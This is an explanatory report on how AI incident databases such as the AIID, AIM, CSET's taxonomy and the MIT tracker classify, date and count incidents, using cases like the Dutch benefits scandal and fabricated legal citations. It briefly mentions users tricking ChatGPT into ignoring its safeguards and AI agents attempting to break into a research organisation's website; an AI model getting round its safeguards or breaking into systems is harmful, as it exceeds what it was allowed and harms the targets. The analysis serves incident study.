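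Themes also depend on the method that produces them. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a Fordham University study, ran four methods on 3,494 AIM records from January 2014 to October 2024. Some put each record into exactly one group, while others allowed several. Six themes appeared consistently, but the methods did not always agree on which records belonged to them. Agreement was 84–89% for autonomous vehicles and only 66–68% for face recognition. One likely reason is that stories about face recognition overlap with other themes, such as bias, so a wrongful arrest could reasonably go under either.

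The researchers' results suggest that a small change in the share of a theme like face recognition could come from how someone drew the theme's boundaries. A theme like autonomous vehicles should be less sensitive to this. The researchers chose their methods independently, so their results don't test the OECD's 14 clusters.

### A reporting form without a link to earlier incidents

AIM currently draws only on news articles, but the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and decisions by regulators. Submissions will follow the framework for governments and other organisations set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It is partly intended to help them learn from harms elsewhere and so prevent "similar incidents from occurring again".

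The framework has 29 fields, and none records whether an incident repeats an earlier one. Perset and colleagues chose the fields from 88 candidates they collected from four existing resources, including AIM and the AIID. They included 10 because at least three of the four resources used them, and another 19 because those fields added useful information. They describe the AIID's taxonomies but not its variants.

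Several fields could still help someone recognise a repeat, including those for the name and version of the AI system and the steps needed to reproduce the incident. The "date of first known occurrence" field implies that a single submission may describe something that happened more than once. A submitter could mention an earlier case under "additional information", but a sentence there would be harder to process with software than an incident number in its own field.

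All of these fields are optional. The seven mandatory fields are the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A complete submission can therefore omit the system's name and the date, two of the most useful facts for deciding whether two reports describe the same event. If a passenger and a taxi company both report a crash and leave those fields blank, AIM may have little to compare except two descriptions written from opposing points of view.

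Perset and colleagues let other organisations that adopt the framework make more fields mandatory. A national regulator could therefore require the system's name and the date. It could also add a field for the ID number of any earlier incident and ask whether the new report concerns the same event or a repeat.

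## How the CSET taxonomy sorts incidents into recurring types

CSET's annotators answered the same questions about every incident, such as which sector used the system and how many people died. Analysts can then find recurring types by filtering the answers. For example, someone studying road safety can select the transport incidents that injured people, and someone studying discrimination can cross-tabulate race against sector. The annotators never had to decide whether one incident repeated another, and the CSET taxonomy, like the OECD's reporting form, has no field for an earlier incident's number.

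### The four elements of an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase require four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment.

Requiring a direct link between the AI and the harm excludes some accidents in which an AI system was present. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash had nothing to do with the AI. CSET's definition of AI excludes rule-based and statistical algorithms, which rules out other cases. For decades, US doctors used a formula for estimating kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients. The definition excludes this case even though the formula is directly linked to the harm.

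One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle over the road. This case has all four elements. Hoffmann and Frase count it as an AI harm because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her late. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported from US investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. To count as an AI harm, the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or behaved differently, but the AI need not be the only cause.

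CSET's annotators also coded incidents that turned out not to meet this definition, and the AI Incident Database publishes totals with and without them. Excluding these incidents changes the totals for some types much more than for others.

| Category | All coded incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Differential treatment by race | 43 | 37 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
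| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

Law enforcement and education have almost the same number of incidents in the first column, but law enforcement has more than twice as many as education in the second.

### Kinds and levels of harm

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which an outsider usually cannot. For example, a broken arm is tangible, but a child's distress at a violent video is intangible because the child may be upset without crying.

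CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm, and its own annotators disagreed more often about the intangible kind. In one incident CSET discussed, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the spoiled broadcast a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

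The taxonomy covers three kinds of tangible harm: physical injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. It also covers three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech and misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of human rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these three intangible harms partly because annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. They left out privacy violations and psychological harm but said that future editions might add such categories.

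For tangible harm, annotators also record whether the harm occurred or only could have. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, the case is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the case is a harm issue with no imminent danger. The fault is the same in all three cases, but an analyst who selects only harm events would find just the first. For intangible harm, the taxonomy does not separate events from issues, because the AIID's reports often lack the necessary detail.

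### The fields used for comparison

The annotators' questions run to several dozen fields, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines one by one. These are among the most useful for finding incidents of the same type:

| Field | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Sector | Where the system was in use, with more than one answer allowed |
| Harm type | The tangible or intangible harm, and the basis of any differential treatment |
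| Harmed entity | For tangible harm, a specific entity that someone could in principle identify; for intangible harm, a group with a shared characteristic is enough |
| Link to the technology | Yes, no or maybe |
| Autonomy | Whether the system acted alone, acted under human oversight or only advised a person |
| Intent | Whether somebody developed or deployed the system to do harm |

A small difference in a definition can move an incident from one type to another. On the annotators' page, a system belongs to the middle level of autonomy if a human can observe it and override its decisions in real time. The AI Incident Database's page of charts describes the same level as one where a human "actively observes" the system. Uber's car had a safety driver who could have overridden it, so it fits the first description. It fits the second less well, because she does not seem to have been watching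 the road. According to a police report included in the database's *Incident 4*, she was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash.

The date fields can hide repetition. When an incident includes several occurrences, annotators enter the date of the earliest. If an editor has filed ten crashes over three years as one incident, an analyst counting incidents by year will find one in the first year and none in the other two.

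### Two incidents coded side by side

Two AIID incidents show how cases with little else in common can be grouped by a shared harm. In the first, a risk prediction system used by the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. It flagged immigrant families disproportionately because it treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The authority stopped the families' payments, which drove thousands of households into debt.

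The second is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 200*, in which fraudsters demanded a transfer of €220,000 by phone from a UK firm's chief executive, allegedly using AI to imitate the voice of the executive's boss. Hoffmann and Frase describe both cases as financial loss. The other values below come from applying CSET's definitions to the reported facts, and CSET's annotators might have chosen some of them differently.

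| Field | Dutch childcare benefits | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Public administration | Unclear |
| AI system involved | Yes | Yes, if the allegation is correct |
| Tangible harm | Financial loss, which occurred | Financial loss, which occurred |
| Identifiable entity | Yes, the accused families | Yes, the firm |
| Direct link to the technology | Yes, the system's errors led to the accusations | Yes, the imitation deceived the chief executive |
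| Detrimental content | No | Yes, impersonation |
| Differential treatment | Yes, by nationality | No |
| Built or deployed to do harm | No | Yes, by the fraudsters; the developer is unknown |

An analyst who filters for financial loss will find both incidents and could accurately report that AI had twice caused people to lose money. But a tax authority trying to avoid another benefits scandal would learn very little from the phone call, because ringing the boss back on a known number could have protected the firm but would not have helped the families.

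Adding a second filter to financial loss separates the two cases. Differential treatment leaves only the Dutch case, and detrimental content leaves only the fraud. Analysts need the individual records to narrow a broad type this way, because the published charts give totals for one field at a time. The charts show 14 law-enforcement incidents and 37 involving race that meet CSET's definition, so anywhere from none to 14 could belong to both groups.

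### The coding procedure and its end

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection of them before publication. The AIID warns that mistakes still happen and invites readers to report them.

Under the instructions, annotators could record discrimination only on clear evidence and had to mark conflicting accounts as unsure. They were not to assume that discrimination had occurred because they expected it. The instructions also warned that annotators would probably lack enough information about the system's technical methods, in which case they should enter "unclear" in that field. The data therefore probably show who was harmed and in what setting more reliably than what went wrong inside the software.

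CSET stopped after coding only part of the AIID. It had coded 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote about the project in 2024. They described the framework more as an illustration of what annotation could do than as a solution to the AIID's annotation problems. According to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*, contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies, so the AIID's editors had no obligation to continue CSET's.

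The cut-off makes later counts misleading. The chart will show 43 incidents of differential treatment by race however many more are added to the AIID. A plot of those incidents by year would decline to zero even if real cases were becoming more common. More careful dating would not fix this, because an event from 2020 has no CSET codes if it was added to the AIID after the coding stopped.

The AIID now has more than five times as many incidents as CSET coded, but an analyst cannot simply multiply 43 by five, because that would assume the coded incidents are typical. CSET did not choose them at random, and the mix of incidents has changed. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022, much of which CSET's coding missed.

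### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET returned to the AIID after the annotation project ended. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) started with the more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth and traced what she calls the chain of harm, the series of events leading from an AI system's deployment to the injury or loss. She found recurring patterns in these chains and sorted them into six mechanisms.

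| Mechanism | How the harm happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | Users turn a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users faking celebrities' voices with a commercial tool |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attackers exploit a weakness in the system | Users tricking ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards |
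| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | A care-allocation algorithm in Arkansas mishandling cerebral palsy |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system do not correct it | Reviewers accepting a voice-recognition system's flawed accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where it is in use | Starbucks' scheduling software giving staff unpredictable hours |

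Hoffmann then tested the six categories on a random sample of 200 AIID incidents. She needed new cases because CSET had not selected the original ones at random, and because the AIID had grown by more than half since the first stage began in 2023. An incident could have more than one mechanism, such as when a driver-assistance system makes an error that an inattentive driver fails to correct.

AI failures were the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. The cloned-voice fraud has the same problem, since nobody has identified the developer. The sample could therefore include up to 48 more misuse cases than those confirmed.

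Intent was also hard to judge. Some developers set out to do harm and others could not have foreseen it, but many were careless or ignored an obvious danger. Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, so she classed unclear cases as integration harm rather than harm by design. This is fair to developers, but it may make integration harm look more common and harm by design less common than they are.

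Hoffmann concludes that no single remedy will prevent AI harms. Better security does not help Starbucks' staff, and performance tests will not make a tired driver pay attention. She also argues that a model's capabilities are a poor guide to the harm it will do, because many incidents involve specialised systems with modest capabilities. Her examples show that such systems can do serious damage, but not how risk changes with capability, which would require knowing how many systems of each kind are in use. She wants governments to require incident reports with detailed information about the system, which would also help to resolve cases like the 48.

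### Why a mechanism is closer to "the same failure"

Two incidents with the same mechanism are more likely to need a similar remedy than two with the same harm. Arkansas's algorithm cut home care hours for people with disabilities, although many recipients' needs had not changed. Its mistakes affected more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries, and neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced an inspection. A filter for financial loss might find only the Dutch case, because the Arkansas patients lost care rather than money. But both governments relied on software that made mistakes about people who needed help. Hoffmann's recommendation that a human review disputed decisions could have helped in either country, but it would not have helped against the voice fraud.

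Even so, six mechanisms are too few to identify a particular failure. Arkansas's algorithm miscalculated care for people with certain conditions, including cerebral palsy. COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann classes both as AI failures, but correcting the Arkansas error would not reduce the racial disparities in COMPAS. The AIID's test for variants would separate the two cases because they involve different systems.

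Mechanism and harm are most informative together. "Financial loss through misuse" describes a set of frauds that a bank might prevent. "Financial loss" alone also includes the Dutch families, and "misuse" alone also includes the celebrity voices. Because CSET coded only part of the AIID and Hoffmann classified a separate random sample, analysts who want both labels for every incident would have to do much of the labeling themselves.

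### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code incidents. It covers 1,600 AIID incidents, according to its front page, *How is AI harming us?* The company Arcola AI built and runs the software, which reads the raw reports for each incident and classifies the incident by risk, cause and severity of harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 harm categories. The original ten build on CSET's, and the project later added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model rates every incident in each category on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Hoffmann and Frase had planned a severity measure for CSET's taxonomy but had not yet added one in 2023.

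An analyst has to choose a threshold on the rating scale before counting incidents. Every incident has a rating for financial loss, even if nobody lost money, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Someone who counts every rating above negligible will find more cases than someone who counts only the top two levels, but both could call the result the number of financial harms.

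The project also notes that the AIID depends on voluntary submissions, which vary in quality and introduce sampling bias, and that the language model still misclassifies some incidents. The scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The project therefore treats its trends as indicative and advises further analysis to confirm them.

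The MIT AI Incident Tracker appears to disagree with CSET about intent. Hoffmann found that most incidents in her sample arose from unintentional mechanisms, while the tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional. The difference may come partly from her rule for doubtful cases and partly from newer incidents, because the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in the tracker rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

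A change of software can also change the counts. After a pilot study on ten incidents, the MIT AI Incident Tracker announced plans in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) to reclassify the whole AIID with a different model and revised instructions. An incident could then change type even though nobody had learned anything new about it. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change would need to know which version produced them.

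### Types that analysts can redraw

The main strength of CSET's approach is that the same incidents can be reclassified. The taxonomy's first edition had a category for psychological harm, under which the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists 18 incidents. The second edition dropped the category, and the MIT tracker brought it back. The AIID's editors didn't have to merge, split or renumber any incidents because of these changes. If they changed their test for variants, they might have to refile the affected records one by one.

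People can also misuse this flexibility. An advocate who finds three wrongful arrests can widen the type to all policing errors, or even all errors by public bodies, to get a number large enough for a headline. A supplier can narrow the type until only one case remains. Each count may be accurate, so readers need to know how the analyst defined the type and preferably whether the analyst chose that definition before seeing the results.

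Incidents in the same category, even a narrow one, can have different causes. Hoffmann counts at least eleven AIID incidents in which faulty face recognition led to a wrongful arrest. They share the same harm, broad mechanism and kind of user, which is about as close a match as CSET's fields usually allow. But one error may have come from a poor photograph and another from a model that performs badly on darker skin, and the police forces may have bought their software from different companies. A police chief therefore cannot tell from the count whether replacing one product would have prevented one of those arrests or most of them.

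## Where one event ends and another begins

A wrongful arrest is fairly easy to count because it has a date, a place and a suspect. Other AI harms are harder to separate into events. A benefits office may mistreat the same family for years, and a propaganda operation may publish a new fake every day. Such a harm could count as one event or a thousand, depending on where someone decides one event ends and the next begins.

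Paeth and colleagues looked for AIID incidents that were hard to handle with the database's editing methods. Three of the difficulties they describe, which can all occur in one case, affect how editors separate events: unclear timing, multiplicity, and harm visible only in aggregate.

### Timing, multiplicity and aggregate harm

An AI system may do harm long before anyone notices, and the damage may last long after somebody switches the system off. Every AIID incident still needs a date, though a single date does not show how long an episode lasted. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, in an ongoing episode, the date when harm first occurred. If editors can establish neither, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, as a last resort, the publication date of an article.

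The AIID proposed variants to address multiplicity, which arises when one system fails many people in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues mention translation software that repeats gender stereotypes.

An editor can file such repeats as variants only if the sources distinguish one event from another, and often they do not. Incident 711 is about a US regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. It counts as one incident, however many crashes the regulator is investigating. Any of those crashes that also has its own record is counted again.

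Some incidents have no identifiable individual event. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted that the election was legitimate. Suppose YouTube recommended such videos to 300 of 1,000 doubters and to 100 of 1,000 other users. The doubters received 200 more recommendations than they would have at the other users' rate, but nobody could tell which 200 of the 300 were extra. Showing that any particular viewer came to harm would be even harder.

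In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID records such cases as incidents. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the events behind it, so incident 348 might not qualify as an incident today. The new rule could therefore lower a count of harms to society even if the harms were as common as before.

### One scandal, 43,000 parents or many more decisions

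From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office ran a risk model monthly on applications for rent and childcare benefits. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The model did not decide who received money. The false accusations of fraud against Dutch families became known as the childcare benefits scandal, and the government resigned over them in January 2021.

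Paeth and colleagues use the scandal to show the tension between recording one umbrella event and recording the harm to each family as a separate incident. A database could divide it further and record every wrongful decision.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the Dutch tax fraud accusations as a single incident, Incident 101, *Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm*. It has six reports and is dated 1 September 2018, more than five years after the model's first run. One report describes a student who received a demand for repayment in 2012, and another dates the false accusations from 2013.

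The starting date depends on whether the incident is the whole scandal, which had begun by 2012, or only the AI system's part in it, which cannot have begun before April 2013. The end date is just as unclear, because children were still in foster care and families were still in debt after the model's last run.

A single record makes it easy to see the scandal as a whole, including its political consequences, but it can also include reports that belong under another incident. Two of the six reports on incident 101 are about a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, which the consulting firm Accenture first developed and the city later took over. This was a different system used by a different authority, so by the AIID's rules it should be a separate incident. The editors may have added the two articles as background. But if Rotterdam appeared nowhere else in the database, anyone counting incidents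 would miss it.

Recording each family separately would show how many people the scandal hurt, although the number is disputed. The reports on incident 101 give figures of 26,000 families and over 20,000 parents. The Dutch government has since recognised over 43,000 of about 69,000 applicants as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

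The newspaper NRC then reported that at least 20,000 parents had been wrongly recognised, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If so, the true number would be about 23,000 or lower. The state secretary called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. Settling the question would require assessing every parent again, which the state secretary refuses to do.

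Even if the number of victims were undisputed, it would not be the number of people the algorithm harmed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to the algorithmic system. But the ministry recognises parents as victims if, for example, officials stopped their benefit without an individual assessment or demanded too many documents, and officials could do either without the model. None of the ministry's five criteria for bias against an individual parent concerns whether the model selected the case. An unknown share of the benefits office's 43,000 victims were therefore also harmed by its software.

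Counting decisions would show how persistently directie Toeslagen, the office responsible, made the same mistake. Nobody seems to have published a total for wrongful decisions. In a privacy assessment, the office mentions hundreds of thousands of changes to applications a month, but that figure covers all benefits and includes correct decisions.

One family can account for many decisions. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* concerns a mother whose benefits the office reclaimed or withheld for eight benefit years, partly rightly. A court in The Hague ruled that the state must also compensate her three children. The case could therefore count as one parent, four people or up to eight wrongful decisions, assuming one per year.

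The choice of unit also affects which families seem most important. Suppose the office makes eight wrongful decisions about one family and one about each of four others. A count of 5 families doesn't show that one family suffered two-thirds of the decisions, and a count of 12 decisions doesn't show that most of the families suffered only one.

| One record for | Number | What it makes visible | What it hides |
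|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scandal | 1 | The shared pattern and the political consequences | How many people suffered, and for how long |
| Each recognised parent | Over 43,000, in dispute | How many parents may need compensation | Repeated decisions about one parent, and harm to children |
| Each wrongful decision | Unknown | How often the office repeated its mistake | How many people the decisions affected |

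### A campaign and a deepfake within it

For disinformation campaigns, Atherton and McGregor allow the AIID's editors to create one record for the campaign and another for a single event within it. The campaign must be a bounded operation, and the event must have something of its own worth finding, such as a date, victim or response. The same report may support both records. Editors are not supposed to create a record for every post or image.

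Paeth and colleagues give examples at both levels. Incident 602 concerns Russia's use of AI in campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Incident 755 concerns a single deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake received enough coverage to have its own record, while journalists often described the wider campaigns as a continuing problem.

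Paeth and colleagues do not say whether the deepfake belonged to the campaigns in incident 602. If it did, a total that included both records would count the deepfake's harm twice.

The total is even harder to interpret when an operation and several of its events have separate records. Suppose an operation publishes 40 fake videos, and the AIID has one record for the operation and three more for individual videos. The database would count four incidents, which matches neither the number of operations (one) nor the number of videos (40).

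Atherton and McGregor ask editors to make the boundaries explicit and to link the two records as related incidents. This helps a person who reads both records, but it does not help software much, because editors use the same link for separate events that merely share a company or a lawsuit. A program would remove real repeats if it subtracted every related incident, and would count the three videos twice if it subtracted none. A separate "part of" link would solve this.

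### Lawsuits, fines and recalls

Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a lawsuit or recall over the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance would count as part of the original incident, just as the regulator's notice does, even if later reports add victims or correct the figures.

Suppose the robotaxi blocks the ambulance in January, a regulator issues a notice in March, the patient's family sues in June, and the company recalls its cars in September. The AIID would record one incident with several reports. The three later developments would fall outside AIM's four-day window, so unless its software matched them to the first story, AIM would have four records by September.

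If a second car blocked an ambulance in October, the correct total would be two obstructions, but AIM could show five. Four of those records would describe the better-publicised obstruction, and a reader might conclude that the cars were failing every few months.

The Dutch scandal has produced this kind of news for years. Dachwitz reports in *Childcare benefits scandal* that the government accepted a fine of €2.75 million for the tax authority's unlawful use of nationality data. Under the AIID's rule, both the fine and the ruling on the three children belong to incident 101. Software that compares summaries could easily treat them as new incidents, because one story is about data protection and the other a family's claim for damages.

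A later document can also reveal a real repeat. Atherton and McGregor note that a recall notice may establish previously undocumented incidents. If the September notice listed four earlier obstructions, an editor would attach the notice to the January incident and also consider creating four new records.

### When to split and when to lump

Splitting gives each event its own record, while lumping puts several events into one record. Splitting keeps each victim, place and response easy to find, which is why the AIID's editors sometimes prefer a new incident to a variant. It is also easier to undo, because anyone can combine separate records later, whereas dividing a combined record means going back to the reports, which may not describe the events separately.

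Lumping saves a lot of work. The AIID has about 1,600 incidents, so giving each recognised Dutch parent a record would make that one scandal about 27 times as large as the rest of the database and require tens of thousands of entries about private people. Atherton and McGregor prefer to leave out victims' names that add nothing to the record.

Lumping also keeps publicity from inflating the count. Suppose two operations each publish 40 fake videos. The first imitates celebrities, so journalists write about five of its videos individually. The second imitates local officials, and journalists report only on the campaign as a whole. An editor who lumps will create one record for each operation. If the editor instead creates a record for each campaign and another for each well-documented video, the first operation will have six records and the second will have one, although the operations are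 the same size.

Neither method suits every question. Lumping related events into one incident works for counting how many disinformation operations have used AI. But checking whether a company's cars kept blocking ambulances after a warning requires splitting the obstructions into separate incidents, because the answer depends on which ones came after it. A database could support both uses if it recorded a few more facts.

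| Question | What to count | What the database needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| How many separate operations have there been? | Campaigns | Which smaller events are part of which campaign |
| How many people did the system harm? | People | A number of victims, with its source and date |
| Did the failure continue after a warning? | Individual events | The date of each event and each response |
| Has the failure spread to another city? | Individual events | The place of each event |

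The AIID's editors can attach responses to an incident and explain in a note how they chose its boundary. But the note is optional free text, and the incident fields that Atherton and McGregor list do not include the number of events or victims.

Adding victim counts to existing records would take much less work than creating thousands of new ones. The record for Incident 101 could list 26,000 families in 2021 and over 43,000 recognised parents in 2026, with a note that NRC disputes the second figure. The record would also need more dates to show whether the harm continued after a warning. Even a start and an end date would show that the Dutch model ran for more than six years.

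## When the system and the cause count as the same

An editor has to decide whether two separate crashes a month apart are instances of the same failure. The AIID's variant test depends on whether the system and the cause are the same, but news stories are often vague about both. Companies replace a product's software without changing its name, and people who misuse a chatbot often never reveal which one they used.

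### Names that outlast the models behind them

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. The AI Incident Database's page for *Gemini*, Google's AI model and chatbot, lists complaints about racial inaccuracies in February 2024, a threatening message to a user that November, a Florida man's suicide in 2025, and an attempt by AI agents in October 2026 to break into a research organisation's website. None of the summaries gives a model version, so a reader cannot tell which of these incidents, if any, involved the same software.

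Searching by name can also miss incidents. The AIID has a second page for the same product, titled *Google Gemini*, which lists a 2025 case about a chatbot account registered to a child. If editors merged the two pages, the total for Gemini would rise although nothing new had happened. The first page also lists the threatening message with Gemini as the deployer, a field that the guide now reserves for whoever used the system. A search of only the systems field would miss it.

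"The same system" can mean at least four things:

- the same product, which is the name a user sees
- the same model family, which is all the models a developer releases under one name
- the same model version, which is one particular trained model
- the same deployment, which is one version as a particular organisation has set it up, with its own instructions, data and staff

In an invented example, a chatbot called Iris falsely tells a user that a local teacher has a criminal record. Iris is running version 1 of its developer's model at the time. Four more false accusations follow.

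| Later false accusation | Same product | Same family | Same version | Same deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, a week later, still on version 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iris, two years later, on version 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A bank's help desk, on version 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An airline's help desk, on version 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Number of repeats** | **2** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

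Counting by product and counting by version each give two repeats, but not the same two. One count includes Iris's accusation two years later, and the other includes the bank's.

Atherton and McGregor do not specify the level at which the variant test should compare systems. They define an AI system broadly enough to include its data, operators and workflows, and note that the relevant object is not always a model alone. That definition supports comparing deployments, but editors tag systems by product in some records and by version in others, depending partly on what the sources disclose.

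It makes most sense to compare systems at the level where the cause lies. If training caused version 1 to invent criminal records, the bank's help desk probably has the same fault, but Iris on version 4 may not. If the cause was instead an instruction from Iris's developer to answer even when unsure, the fault could persist through every change of model, and the bank's help desk might never have had it.

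Always treating each version as a separate system would favour companies that update often. A carmaker that revised its software every month could have the same crash every month without any being recorded as a variant. Always treating the whole product as one system would instead count mistakes that engineers may have fixed years ago against the current software.

### When nobody names the tool

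Choosing a level doesn't help if nobody knows which system was involved. The system is often unknown when court filings cite invented cases. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, receives some that do not exist, and submits them to a judge. The harm is almost the same from one filing to the next.

The French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on AI-hallucinated material. He had identified 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), 2,184 by 10 October. Vaquill downloaded his data on 12 October and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which only 117 (20%) name a tool.

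Another 321 entries give the tool as "Implied". Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports that Charlotin uses this label when a court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it. A further 145 entries say "Unidentified". Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used an earlier copy of the data, from October 2025, and found a named tool in 34 of 114 US cases, or 30%. She and Vaquill selected their cases differently, so the fall from 30% to 20% may not be a real trend, but most of the tools are unknown in both samples.

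When an entry doesn't name the tool, Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer the developer from a law firm's clients, the style of the output or a product's popularity. An editor who assumed ChatGPT in these cases would be blaming OpenAI for hundreds of filings without evidence about any one of them. The assumption might often be right, since about half of the entries that do name a tool mention ChatGPT or one of the GPT models behind it.

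At least 470 of the 587 entries therefore contain too little information to satisfy the variant test, however closely they resemble each other. An editor can still tag them with a general class, such as AI-assisted legal drafting systems, and link some as related incidents. If judges started ordering lawyers to name their tools, the number of possible variants would jump even if chatbots invented cases no more often than before.

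A tool's name does not always identify the system that caused the errors, either. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which a US appeals court decided in February 2026, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources. Vaquill notes that the court did not determine which of her sources had produced the errors. The name "ChatGPT" can also cover several systems. Pfefferkorn used it for every version of the chatbot, including law firms' in-house versions and a separate app that runs on it.

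One family-court attorney in her sample was responsible for filings in four cases within 30 days. The AIID counts operators and workflows as part of a system, so an editor might argue that the attorney and his tool were one system. However, he could have switched chatbots between filings. Linking the incidents as related is safer, and the shared lawyer is a good enough reason to do so.

The missing name matters much less to a judge, because checking every citation before filing would catch invented cases from any chatbot. Vaquill recommends this rule to law firms. The variant test is designed to find repeated failures of a product, so it misses a mistake that thousands of people repeat with different products.

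### Known causes and likely ones

Even when two events involve the same system, an editor has to compare their causes, and it matters whether those causes are established or only suspected. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the AI Incident Database's sets of categories, has fields for a system's known goal, known technology and known technical failure.

The two cars discussed earlier, one that misread a stop sign and one that braked unexpectedly, show why the word "known" is useful. An annotator could enter driving as the goal of both systems. The annotator could also enter the misreading as the first car's technical failure, but could not enter one for the second car until somebody found out why it braked.

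If an annotator guessed that the second car had also misread something and recorded the guess as a known failure, the two incidents would look like a match, and anyone filtering the data later would have no reason to doubt it. A likely cause is still worth recording separately, because investigators can use it to decide what to check.

### Whether one repair would be enough

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, has a more practical way to compare causes. It assigns numbers to flaws, not attacks, so the people who assign them have to decide when two problems are the same flaw. McGregor and colleagues drew on CVE when they separated incidents from issues, but the AIID did not adopt its rule for counting.

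Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, numbering authorities should consider whether flaws are "Independently Fixable". Roughly, two flaws should have separate numbers if an engineer could repair one and leave the other in place. If one problem occurs only when another does, the two should share a number. The CVE Program (2016) had proposed this test in a draft, to replace counting by vulnerability type.

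The test can solve a problem that the AIID's wording leaves open. In the invented shop example, the watchlist photograph was blurred in Leeds, eight years old in Hull, and both blurred and eight years old in York, so the number of variants could depend on which ejection an editor recorded first.

Asking about repairs gives the same answer whichever ejection came to light first. The supplier could reject blurred photographs without deleting old ones, or the reverse, so there are two flaws. The Leeds ejection involved the first, the Hull ejection involved the second, and the York ejection may have involved both.

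The rules also cover flaws that affect several products. If the products share the faulty code, they share one number. If they do not, each should have its own. The instructions for doubtful cases differ:

| What is uncertain | CVE's default |
|---|---|
| Whether two problems can be fixed independently | One number |
| Whether two products share the faulty code | Separate numbers |

The second default resembles the AIID's preference for linking incidents as related when the system is unknown. In both cases, an editor needs evidence before treating two products as the same source of harm.

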